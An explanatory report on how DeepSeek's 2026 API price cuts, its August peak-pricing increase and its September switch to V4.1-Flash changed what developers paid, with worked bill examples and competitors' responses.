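# How developers and competitors responded to DeepSeek's August 2026 price increase

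## How are AI models priced, and how did DeepSeek's cuts start a price war?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, China, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It develops large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and computer code, and sells access to them to businesses and programmers. In April 2026 it released two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, and over the following month it cut its prices so far that competitors in China began cutting theirs. On 13 August 2026 it announced much higher prices, effective four days later. How much the increase affected customers depended on what they had been paying and on how AI use is billed.

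### What a customer pays for

Most of the customers here are companies and programmers whose software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), rather than people typing into a chat window. The provider charges for each request by the token, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Providers publish a list price per million tokens, and the bill is the number of tokens times that price.

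Each model has three such prices. The highest is for output tokens, which the model generates, including any reasoning before its answer. Input, the text the customer sends, has two prices because much of it is repeated. A coding agent (a program that uses a model to write and edit software over many steps) typically resends its whole history with each request, as Cloudflare explains to its developers, and often adds only a few lines. If the provider has stored the repeated text in processed form, it can skip most of the work of processing it again. It therefore sells this cached input at a steep discount and charges the full input price only for the rest, called uncached input.

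In August 2024, DeepSeek began storing customers' text on disk and set the cached price at a tenth of the uncached one (DeepSeek, 2024). The French developer Mistral also charges a tenth, according to its *Prompt caching*. DeepSeek's discount applies only if the repeated text matches from the first token. Its *Context Caching* gives the example of a customer who sends the same long financial report three times with a different question at the end. The customer pays the full rate for the report in the first two requests. The system then recognises the shared opening and stores it separately, so the third request gets the discount. DeepSeek does not guarantee a match, and it clears unused text after some hours or days.

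Suppose, then, that a coding agent makes 100 requests in a day. Each carries 50,000 tokens of input, 45,000 of them repeated, and the model writes 2,000 tokens in reply. At the V4-Pro prices that DeepSeek charged before August, the day costs 41 cents:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 4,500,000 | $0.003625 | $0.016 |
| Uncached input | 500,000 | $0.435 | $0.218 |
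| Output | 200,000 | $0.87 | $0.174 |
| Total | | | $0.408 |

Cached text makes up 90% of the input but 4% of the bill. Without any cache hits, the same work would have cost $2.35.

Because three prices per model are awkward to compare, analysts often calculate a blended price, which is the average price per million tokens for an assumed mix of cached input, uncached input and output. Customers care more about the cost per task, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model needs to finish the job. A model with a low token price can lose some of that advantage if it uses many tokens. In a technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on launch day, DeepSeek attributes V4-Pro's best test scores to "the expansion of reasoning tokens", which customers pay for at the output rate.

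DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its models, so other companies, known as hosts, can run these open-weight models and sell access at their own prices. Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway let customers use many models and providers through a single account, so switching suppliers can require changing only a line of code.

### The first round, May 2024

Chinese model makers had been through a price war before. In May 2024 DeepSeek was charging one yuan, about 14 US cents, per million input tokens for its model DeepSeek-V2. In mid-May ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its best model, Doubao Pro, at 0.8 yuan per million, which it claimed was 99% below the industry average. On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of some of its Qwen models by up to 97%. Baidu responded within hours by making two of its lighter Ernie models free for businesses, and the speech-technology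 company iFlytek cut its prices the next day.

DeepSeek is often credited with starting the price war, and the order of events fits. But *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024), a Fortune report written during that round of cuts, begins with ByteDance and does not mention DeepSeek. Lim attributed the cuts to a habit of Chinese business and pointed to similar price wars in electric cars and cloud computing.

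### DeepSeek's cuts of April and May 2026

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro's list price was $1.74 per million tokens of uncached input and $3.48 per million tokens of output; V4-Flash cost $0.14 and $0.28. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, compared these prices with those of American models and found V4-Pro the cheapest of the large models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 for input and $30 for output, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 and $25. The gap among Chinese models was small. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported an output price of $4 for Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

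At launch, V4-Pro was cheap by American standards and fairly ordinary by Chinese ones. It cost about twelve times as much as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek attributed the difference to a shortage of high-end computing power. The company expected to lower V4-Pro's price later in the year, once Huawei was making more of its new Ascend 950 AI chips.

One day later, on Saturday 25 April, DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%, at first only until 5 May (Gülen, 2026, *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount*). On 26 April it cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level across all its models, effective immediately, according to a company post reproduced by TechNews (2026). This was the only cut that spring that applied to V4-Flash, lowering its cached input price from 0.2 yuan per million tokens to 0.02. DeepSeek later extended the V4-Pro discount to 31 May, and on 22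 May it announced that the discounted price would become the regular one.

The two April cuts multiplied each other on cached input, where the V4-Pro price fell by 97.5%. The last column applies each set of prices to the coding agent's day from above:

| V4-Pro, per million tokens | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | The example day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April, launch | $0.145 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $2.22 |
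| 25 April, 75% discount | $0.03625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.55 |
| 26 April, cached input cut | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.41 |
| 22 May, discount made permanent | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $0.41 |

For such a customer, the effective reduction was 82%, more than the advertised 75%, and it was complete by 26 April. The May decision, which drew most of the headlines, kept the price from quadrupling on 1 June but did not lower anyone's bill. Avoiding that increase matters to a company deciding whether to build a product on the model.

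The footnote on DeepSeek's pricing page said only that the V4 Pro price would be "officially adjusted to 1/4 of the original price", not how long the new price would last. Readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News copied the footnote into the thread *DeepSeek makes the V4 Pro price discount permanent*. The press also reported the cut as permanent, which turned out to be too strong a word. *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts* (Cheng, 2026), one of these reports, said in China Daily that DeepSeek was escalating a price war across the global AI sector.

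Zhang reports in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* that Chinese analysts attributed the cut to lower costs rather than subsidy. V4 needs 27% of the computation and a tenth of the working memory its predecessor needed, and it runs on Chinese chips that cost less to buy. The savings in computation and memory are real, but DeepSeek measured them on prompts of a million tokens, far longer than most requests, and they do not show that six yuan covered the cost of a million output tokens. Digital Pakistan, drawing on Reuters, noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed that the Huawei chips it had been waiting for were the reason for the decision.

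The same analysts saw a second motive: to draw developers in and keep them. Fundraising may have been a third. DeepSeek was seeking outside investors at the time, reportedly at a valuation of $20 billion, and Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) mentioned the price cut and the funding round together in its headline.

### Who cut prices in return

Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, responded most directly. On 27 May, five days after DeepSeek's announcement, it cut the API prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% to match DeepSeek's, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Slashes AI Model API Prices by 99% to Match DeepSeek* (2026). The 99% applies only to the price that fell furthest, so an ordinary bill fell by less. In the week to 1 June, MiMo-V2.5 processed 1.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than ten times the previous week's total,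 according to Jungco's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (2026). Part of that increase was surely people trying out a newly cheap model, and Jungco relayed a warning that Xiaomi might struggle to sustain the price unless they stayed as paying customers.

The other cuts have looser ties to DeepSeek. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, listed them in the South China Morning Post on 16 June:

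- Alibaba offered its newest model, Qwen3.7-Max, at half price. Caixin's timeline dates the offer to 26 May, which would make it a quick reply, but Alibaba tied it to the "618" shopping festival, when Chinese retailers discount nearly everything.
- Tencent cut the price of its own Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70% in the second week of June, along with some other models on its TokenHub platform.
- ByteDance ran a rebate campaign for users of Coze, its platform for building AI agents, and on 15 June introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini at 23 yuan per million tokens, half the price of the standard version. Seedance generates video. It does not compete with V4, and a cheaper new model is not quite a price cut either.
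- MiniMax, a Shanghai developer with a listing in Hong Kong, halved the price of its new flagship M3.

MiniMax's price cut received the closest study. The company released M3 on 1 June at about twice the price of the model it replaced, then permanently halved the price on 8 June. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan took the cut as an admission that customers would not pay the higher price. Their 12 June note, summarised by 卜 in *谁降价谁更弱势* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, argues that no developer willingly cuts prices while demand for AI exceeds the computing power available to serve it.

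It is doubtful that a price cut signals weakness as a general rule, since DeepSeek had just cut its prices by three quarters while short of computing power, and JPMorgan did not read that as weakness. JPMorgan described DeepSeek as the company that had pulled down the price of "good enough" AI for everyone else, and said MiniMax had ended up in the part of the market where DeepSeek sets the price. The analysts added that customers of most independent Chinese developers can switch easily, because they can test several models side by side and divide their traffic among them.

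JPMorgan calculated blended prices by assuming ten input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input cached. For V4-Pro, eight tokens at 0.025 yuan per million, two at 3 yuan and one at 6 yuan gave an average of 1.11 yuan per million. V4-Flash averaged 0.38 yuan and MiniMax M3, after its price cut, 1.45 yuan. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max cost about 7.2 yuan, so even at half price it would have cost more than three times as much as V4-Pro.

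### Prices were also going up

GLM-5.1, the flagship model of the Beijing company Zhipu, had a blended price of 5.45 yuan on the same measure, nearly five times that of V4-Pro. Zhipu raised its API prices three times in the first months of 2026, by at least 30% on each model, according to the technology site TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek*. JPMorgan estimated that the prices had doubled since January while use kept growing, and saw this as a sign that Zhipu could set its own prices. Growing use is only limited evidence of that, because demand was rising across the industry and Zhipu might have grown faster at the old prices. But its customers had not left for DeepSeek in large numbers, even though switching would have saved them most of their bill. JPMorgan said it would change its view if a new DeepSeek model forced Zhipu to cut prices steeply, or if use fell in a way that showed customers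 were sensitive to price.

Zhipu had reason to charge more, having made an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million in 2025. Each request to a model uses computing power, so a provider's costs rise with its sales, and computing was becoming more expensive during these months. The price of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, had risen more than sixfold in half a year, Zhang reported, and Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised API prices by as much as 463%. OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised their prices.

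Some companies raised certain prices while cutting others. Alibaba's cloud business announced increases of 5% to 34% for AI computing and storage in March, and Alibaba discounted Qwen3.7-Max two months later. Tencent's cloud business raised the prices of business subscriptions to its coding assistant CodeBuddy and its office tool WorkBuddy, by 154% for the top version, and Tencent then discounted models in June. Both charged more for hardware and finished tools, where supply was tight or customers had already settled on a product, and less for access to models, which customers could quickly replace with a rival's.

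In the second half of June, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 sold at DeepSeek's rates and MiniMax M3 slightly above them, while Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1 cost several times as much. Analysts who spoke to Jiang expected prices to keep falling because the models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. DeepSeek did not change its prices again until August. In the early hours of 13 August, V4-Pro still cost 3 yuan for uncached input and 6 yuan for output, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版API更新* (2026). But the same newspaper had reported on 29 June that DeepSeek planned to double its API prices at peak hours once the finished version of V4 arrived.

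## What changed in August 2026, and how much more did customers have to pay?

On 29 June, DeepSeek emailed its API customers about a surcharge that was milder than the increase that followed. Once the finished version of V4 came out in mid-July, prices would double during the busiest hours, from 09:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, and stay the same at other times. In the busiest hours, the price of a million output tokens would rise from 6 yuan to 12 on V4-Pro and from 2 yuan to 4 on V4-Flash, according to 蓝鲸财经's *多位DeepSeek API用户确认已收到调价邮件* (2026). DeepSeek said in the email that the surcharge was meant to allow "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026).

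### The surcharge that nobody paid

DeepSeek had not yet introduced peak pricing on 5 August. Karo Zieminski (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, checked its price page that evening and found the old flat prices. DeepSeek wrote there that it would "soon adopt" the surcharge, on a date it had yet to announce. Xu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, wrongly reported on 6 August that peak pricing had begun in mid-July, as did several guides for programmers. A week after Zieminski's check, the finished V4-Pro was already in the documentation, and TechNode found its output price unchanged at $0.87 per million tokens.

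The error probably came from the original timetable. DeepSeek had tied the surcharge to the release of the finished models, which was delayed until 31 July for V4-Flash and mid-August for V4-Pro. By then it had decided on a much larger increase, and no customer paid the June rates.

### The warning and the new price list

On 6 August, DeepSeek announced on its developer platform that it planned to raise all its API prices soon. It expected the increase to be large and asked customers to plan their use accordingly, as 第一财经 reported in *DeepSeek拟上调API服务定价* (2026). The announcement gave no figures or date.

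A week later, on 13 August, DeepSeek (2026) formally launched the finished V4-Pro and announced the new prices, which took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August (midnight in Beijing, at the start of Monday 17 August). Customers thus had eleven days' notice that prices would rise, but little more than three days' notice of how much. The model names did not change, so software that already called V4-Pro could use the finished version without being rewritten, and customers paid the old price for it until the new prices took effect.

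The table combines the yuan prices in 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别"极致性价比"* (2026) with the dollar prices that DeepSeek charges customers abroad:

| Per million tokens | Old price | New off-peak price | New peak price | Peak as a multiple of old (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 yuan ($0.003625) | 0.15 yuan ($0.022) | 0.3 yuan ($0.044) | 12 |
| V4-Pro, uncached input | 3 yuan ($0.435) | 4.5 yuan ($0.66) | 9 yuan ($1.32) | 3 |
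| V4-Pro, output | 6 yuan ($0.87) | 13.5 yuan ($1.98) | 27 yuan ($3.96) | 4.5 |
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 yuan ($0.0028) | 0.05 yuan ($0.007) | 0.1 yuan ($0.014) | 5 |
| V4-Flash, uncached input | 1 yuan ($0.14) | 1.5 yuan ($0.22) | 3 yuan ($0.44) | 3 |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 yuan ($0.28) | 4.5 yuan ($0.66) | 9 yuan ($1.32) | 4.5 |

DeepSeek kept the peak hours it had chosen in June and set the off-peak price at half the peak price. APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models, warned its customers that the off-peak price is not a discount, because every off-peak price is between 50% and 500% higher than the flat price it replaced.

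Prices rose slightly more in dollars than the last column shows, because DeepSeek converted the old and new prices at different exchange rates. The price of V4-Flash output at peak rose 4.7-fold in dollars and 4.5-fold in yuan.

### Four times or 1,100%

Rai (2026) put the increase at more than four times in the Bloomberg report *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, and Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* used the same figure. Chinese coverage gave a far bigger number, as in Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026).

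Both reported increases are correct, but they refer to different prices. Rai and Engadget used V4-Pro's peak output price, which rose from $0.87 to $3.96. The 1,100% figure is the increase in V4-Pro's peak price for cached input, which rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan, or 12 times the old price. *DeepSeek不再白菜价？* (刘, 2026) lists the full range for V4-Pro, from 1.5 times the old price for uncached off-peak input to 12 times for cached peak input.

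Most customers' bills came closer to quadrupling than to rising twelvefold. Cached input had been so cheap that even twelve times the old price added little to an ordinary bill.

### What one bill came to

Take a job on V4-Pro with 9 million tokens of cached input, 1 million of uncached input and 1 million of output:

| | Before | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million cached input tokens | 0.23 yuan | 2.70 yuan | 1.35 yuan |
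| 1 million uncached input tokens | 3.00 yuan | 9.00 yuan | 4.50 yuan |
| 1 million output tokens | 6.00 yuan | 27.00 yuan | 13.50 yuan |
| Total | 9.2 yuan | 38.7 yuan | 19.4 yuan |

The bill is 4.2 times as high as before at peak and 2.1 times as high off-peak. Of the 29.5 yuan added at peak, output accounts for 21 and cached input for about 2.5, even though the price of cached input rose 1,100%. On V4-Flash, the cost of the same job rose by nearly the same proportion, from 3.2 yuan to 12.9 at peak and 6.5 off-peak.

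Under the June plan, this V4-Pro job would have cost 18.5 yuan at peak and 9.2 yuan at any other time. From 17 August, customers paid more for it off-peak than they would have paid at peak under the June plan.

Customers could reduce the increase by running work outside peak hours, which make up seven hours of each day. A customer whose software runs at a steady rate day and night would pay 25 yuan on average for the job, 2.7 times the old price. Moving all of the work to off-peak hours would lower that to 19.4 yuan, the lowest price possible through scheduling alone.

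Customers who need answers while they work have less choice, and for them the increase depended on where they were. With Zieminski's conversions of the peak hours, the same job spread evenly over a working day comes to:

- 34.4 yuan in Beijing, from 09:00 to 18:00, or 3.7 times the old price
- 26.6 yuan in Copenhagen, from 09:00 to 17:00, where the Chinese afternoon peak lasts until noon, or 2.9 times
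- 19.4 yuan in New York, from 09:00 to 17:00, when it is night in China, or 2.1 times

Some Chinese developers had already remarked in June that these hours favoured customers abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek即将实行峰谷定价引热议* (2026). On 22 August, DeepSeek announced that it would charge the off-peak price all weekend, starting the next day (东方财富网, *DeepSeek API计费调整 周末统一按低谷时段价格计费*, 2026). This lowered the average price for the customer with a steady load from 25 yuan to 23.4.

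### Why agents that reread their history paid more

The size of the increase also depended on how much of the input was cached. These three V4-Pro jobs each produce 1 million output tokens:

| Input | Before | Peak | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million uncached, none cached | 36.0 yuan | 117.0 yuan | 3.3 |
| 1 million uncached, 9 million cached | 9.2 yuan | 38.7 yuan | 4.2 |
| 1 million uncached, 99 million cached | 11.5 yuan | 65.7 yuan | 5.7 |

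The last row resembles a long session with a coding agent. At the old prices, the 99 million cached tokens that the agent reread cost 2.5 yuan, less than half as much as the output. At the new peak price they cost 29.7 yuan, more than the output. Developers who had built their agents to reread constantly, because DeepSeek charged almost nothing for it, therefore saw the steepest increases.

Caching still saved customers a lot of money. Without it, the input in that last job would cost 900 yuan at peak. V4-Pro's cached input went from a 120th of the uncached price to a 30th, which was still a much deeper discount than the original price of a tenth.

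V4-Pro's old cached price was only a quarter higher than V4-Flash's, although V4-Pro is a far larger model and cost three times as much for everything else. On the new list, every V4-Pro price is exactly three times the V4-Flash price. Part of the 1,100% increase therefore seems to come from DeepSeek bringing the cached price into line with the others, though the company has not explained the change.

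### Fewer tokens or a smaller model

These figures assume that a job takes as many tokens as before, but the number may have changed. DeepSeek introduced three levels of reasoning effort with the finished models, and customers who pick the lowest for simple work pay for less output. 刘 noted that developers' willingness to pay more would depend on whether the new V4-Pro got more work done with fewer tokens. To keep the example bill at 9.2 yuan during peak hours, the model would need to finish the job with less than a quarter of the tokens.

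Moving to the smaller model was a more realistic way to save. The finished V4-Flash scored 25.2 on a test of AI agents, compared with 15.8 for the April preview of V4-Pro, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (2026). One test is weak evidence, but customers who had been satisfied with the V4-Pro preview could reasonably try V4-Flash. The example job would then cost 30% less during off-peak hours than it had on V4-Pro before the increase, and 40% more at peak.

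### Back to April's prices?

V4-Pro's prices were also high for a day when it launched in April. A million output tokens cost $3.48 then, and the new peak price of $3.96 is only 14% higher. Uncached input, at $1.32, is still 24% below its launch price of $1.74.

Before the May cut, V4-Pro's list prices in yuan were 0.1 for cached input, 12 for uncached input and 24 for output. The example job would have cost 36.9 yuan at those prices. It now costs 38.7 yuan at peak, during Chinese office hours, which is slightly more than before the May cut. Off-peak it costs 19.4 yuan, so customers keep nearly two thirds of what the May cut saved them.

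DeepSeek had never discounted uncached input or output on V4-Flash, so raising those prices did not reverse an earlier cut. At peak, uncached input cost three times as much as in April, and output cost four and a half times as much. Most of DeepSeek's new customers were using V4-Flash.

The increase also changed how DeepSeek's prices compared with those of its Chinese competitors. On the token mix JPMorgan's analysts used in June, V4-Pro's blended price rose from 1.11 yuan per million tokens to 4.31 at peak and 2.15 off-peak. Both figures lie between the June prices of MiniMax M3 (1.45 yuan) and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 (5.45). V4-Flash now cost 1.44 yuan at peak, almost the same as M3. The most expensive models still cost much more. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* lists output prices of $15 for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude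 Fable 5.

### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek has said little about why it raised prices. In the change log that PYMNTS quoted, the company wrote that it was adopting peak and off-peak prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Its only comment there on the general increase was that it was adjusting prices with the official release of the V4 models.

The stated reason can explain why there are two prices, but not why both are so much higher than the old one. A company that only wants to move work out of its busy hours can leave the price for quiet hours unchanged, as DeepSeek planned to do in June. It can also lower that price, as DeepSeek did in February 2025, when it cut night prices by 50% for its V3 model and 75% for its R1 model, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek周末半价优惠，梁文锋再次出招！* (2026). In August 2026, DeepSeek roughly doubled the night price instead.

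A shortage of computing power is the best-supported explanation for the rest. DeepSeek has acknowledged the shortage. Xu reported that the company attributed several service interruptions this year to demand exceeding its computing power and to weaknesses in its own systems, and that the latest, on 22 July, lasted about four hours. DeepSeek also limits each customer to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 to V4-Flash. When a company cannot serve everyone who wants its product, raising the price at all hours reduces demand. It is still an inference that DeepSeek raised its prices for this reason, but it fits what the company has said about its capacity since April.

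There is also good evidence that demand was rising. According to *DeepSeek宣布：将大幅涨价* (每日经济新闻, 2026), the developer platform OpenCode handled 8 trillion tokens with V4-Flash on 1 August, the day after the finished version came out. Customers paid for only 3 trillion of them, and the rest were free trials. *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026) reports that the old and new versions together processed 11.31 trillion tokens on the gateway OpenRouter between 3 and 7 August. That was more than three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, even though OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% a week earlier. DeepSeek was therefore in a fairly strong position when it raised its prices.

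These figures do not measure the load on DeepSeek's own machines, because other hosts may have served part of the traffic. The new release also did not account for all of the traffic. In the ranking that OpenRouter published on 4 August, the April preview of V4-Flash was first and the finished version was eighth. Between the June plan and the August increase, DeepSeek had a four-hour outage and released a model that developers adopted very quickly, which may explain why the increase was so much larger than the one planned in June.

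王超, founder of the think tank 文渊智库, made a similar argument in comments to 北京商报. He had expected prices to rise severalfold, or at least to match those of other Chinese models. He reasoned that companies would start using the finished versions on a large scale, and that higher prices were one way to keep the service usable for them.

Morgan Stanley's analysts offered three reasons in a note of 9 August, which Wallstreetcn summarised. They were working from the warning alone, four days before DeepSeek published any figures:

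- Strong demand for V4 gave DeepSeek more power to set its prices.
- DeepSeek had to balance market share against profit margins so that it could keep paying for research on advanced models.
- Greater use of Chinese chips might have made the models more expensive to run.

Usage data support the point about demand. The other two points are inferences, since DeepSeek does not publish its costs. Lv went further on margins, writing that DeepSeek lost more money the more customers used its models. That is possible, but Lv gave no cost figures, and in May analysts had attributed the price cut to savings in computation and memory.

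The argument about chips is harder to judge. In May, the same Chinese hardware was used to explain low prices, because it cost less to buy. The two accounts are compatible, since a chip that is cheap to buy can still be expensive to run if it needs more time or electricity for the same work. Morgan Stanley said only that running costs might be higher, and DeepSeek has not disclosed its cost of producing a million tokens on any chip.

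DeepSeek was also in the middle of a large fundraising round and preparing to list its shares, possibly before the end of the year. Rai noted that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would for the first time have to weigh investors' expectations against rapid growth and the cost of new computing infrastructure. Higher prices would help show investors that the company could earn money from its models. But DeepSeek was also looking for investors when it cut prices in May, and may have thought then that growth would appeal to them more, so the fundraising alone cannot explain the increase.

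## Did DeepSeek keep the higher prices?

V4-Pro customers paid the August prices for four weeks. On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released a new model, V4.1-Flash, at lower prices. It withdrew V4-Flash the same day, after 24 days at the August prices. At noon Beijing time on 14 September, it began sending all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash and billing them at the new model's rates. Former V4-Pro customers then paid less than before the increase during most hours of the week. Former V4-Flash customers paid somewhat less than in late August, but still much more than at the start of that month.

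### The September price list

TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) lists the new prices in yuan. The dollar prices come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

| V4.1-Flash, per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 0.02 yuan ($0.003) | 0.04 yuan ($0.006) |
| Uncached input | 1 yuan ($0.15) | 2 yuan ($0.30) |
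| Output | 4 yuan ($0.60) | 8 yuan ($1.20) |

Peak hours stayed the same and, as since late August, applied only from Monday to Friday, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026).

*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reports that cached input cost 60% less on V4.1 Flash than on V4-Flash in August, while uncached input cost a third less and output 11% less. The largest reported reduction again applied to cached input, the cheapest kind of token.

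The effect on a bill depends on which model the customer had used before. The table shows the cost of the earlier example job, with 9 million tokens of cached input, 1 million of uncached input and 1 million of output:

| Price list | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | $1.34 | $1.34 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August | $2.84 | $5.68 |
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | $0.45 | $0.45 |
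| V4-Flash, from 17 August | $0.94 | $1.89 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | $0.78 | $1.55 |

Compared with prices before the increase, a former V4-Pro customer pays 42% less off-peak and 16% more at peak. In Beijing, the job costs 9.2 yuan if spread evenly over a working day from 09:00 to 18:00, the same as on V4-Pro in early August. In New York, the whole working day is off-peak, so a customer there pays 42% less.

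Former V4-Flash customers pay 75% more off-peak than they did before the August increase, and 3.5 times as much at peak. The September cut reversed a third of their off-peak increase and less than a quarter of their peak increase. Nearly all of the remaining off-peak increase comes from output, which costs 4 yuan instead of 2, while both input prices are back at their old V4-Flash level in yuan. These customers also received a more capable model, though those who had chosen V4-Flash for simple work may not have needed one.

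### Why the new model costs less to run

DeepSeek attributed the lower prices to a new design. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. It uses 8 billion parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use, so reading a token takes about half as much computation as writing one.

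爱范儿's *DeepSeek发布新模型，Flash把Pro给干掉了* (2026) explains that conventional models process input and output in much the same way, although the two need different amounts of computing. DeepSeek calls its alternative a causal encoder-decoder. It most benefits customers who send a lot of text and get little back, which is typical of agents that read web pages and files.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data it stores for each conversation. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. It keeps them in a KV (key-value) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. DeepSeek reuses these stored results for text it bills as cached input.

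The cache grows with the length of the text, so an agent with a long history takes up a lot of memory. Compared with the previous generation, V4.1-Flash needs an eighth as much disk space for its cache and a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory, the chip component whose price had risen sharply earlier in the year. Where memory limits how many conversations a machine can handle at once, the same machine could now handle about four times as many. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in its Chinese announcement that the cache had shrunk 437-fold since the company's first model.

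Franzen calculated the cost of rereading cached tokens for an agent that sends the same 500,000 tokens in each of 100 requests, or 50 million in total. They cost 15 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak, compared with $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On V4-Pro, the same tokens cost 18 cents before the August increase and between $1.10 and $2.20 after it. Developers whose agents constantly reread their history had faced the steepest increases in August, so they got most of their old discount back.

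### Customers could not keep V4-Pro

DeepSeek announced the switch on 9 September, five days before it took effect. According to 杨's *DeepSeek：将于明日发布 V4.1 Flash 模型，各项指标全面超越 V4 Pro* (2026), the company told API customers that V4.1-Flash surpassed V4-Pro in performance, cost, speed and total time, and that it was redirecting their requests out of responsibility to users. 财新网's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026) reported that developers objected to DeepSeek making that decision for them.

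The objection is reasonable even if the new model is better on average. A company that has tested its product with one model cannot assume that another will handle the same instructions in the same way, and five days is little time to test it. DeepSeek's published results support its claim for several kinds of work. 刘 reported that V4.1-Flash scored highest in DeepSeek's comparison on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and office automation, though it trailed the best American models on graduate-level science questions.

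The switch probably also eased DeepSeek's shortage of computing power. In August it had allowed each customer only a fifth as many simultaneous requests to V4-Pro as to V4-Flash, which suggests V4-Pro was harder to supply. Moving everyone to a model that needs less memory would free up capacity, though at a lower price per token.

### The October update

The bills above assume that V4.1-Flash uses as many tokens for a job as the model it replaced. Output accounts for more than three quarters of the example bill, so if V4.1-Flash produced nearly twice as many output tokens as V4-Pro for the same job, a former V4-Pro customer would lose the whole off-peak saving.

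On 17 October, DeepSeek (2026) released an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, which it described as more capable, faster and less wordy. Shorter output lowers the cost of a task even when the price per token stays the same, and DeepSeek reported that both cost and performance had improved. If the new version wrote a fifth less for the example job, the off-peak bill would fall from $0.78 to $0.66. The saving depends on the work, since a program that asks for one-word answers has little output to shorten.

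### Retreat, planned replacement or lower costs

The reduction came so soon after the increase that it looks like a retreat. Two days before the release, 快科技's *梁子又要升级为梁圣 DeepSeek V4.1内测了* (2026) described lower prices as the change people were most looking forward to. DeepSeek had already stopped charging peak prices at weekends on 22 August. The cheaper V4.1-Flash was still more than two weeks away, so its lower running costs cannot explain that decision. But DeepSeek's machines may have been underused at weekends, in which case charging less made sense even without complaints.

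Other details look less like a retreat. DeepSeek withdrew V4-Pro without ever lowering its token prices. It kept peak pricing, and it set the output price at twice V4-Flash's old level off-peak and four times that level at peak. It also cut the output price least, although output makes up most of an ordinary bill and a company trying to placate its customers would have had good reason to cut that price most.

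The model itself must have been in development well before August, since it has a new architecture and, by DeepSeek's account, new methods of initial training. A company could hardly design and train a model of that size in four weeks. Some users may have had access to it as early as June. 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1灰度测试* (2026) reported on 15 June that users of DeepSeek's website believed they were testing V4.1-Flash. Their evidence was weak, as it rested partly on the model's answers about how recent its knowledge was. Those answers varied from user to user, and 快科技 acknowledged that they might be hallucinations.

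However, DeepSeek could have worked on V4.1-Flash for months and still settled its price the day before the announcement. The June surcharge plan, which would have doubled V4-Flash's prices only at peak, hints at what DeepSeek intended. V4.1-Flash's input prices in yuan match that plan exactly, so for input, at least, DeepSeek returned to what it had intended before the summer. The output price is twice the planned level.

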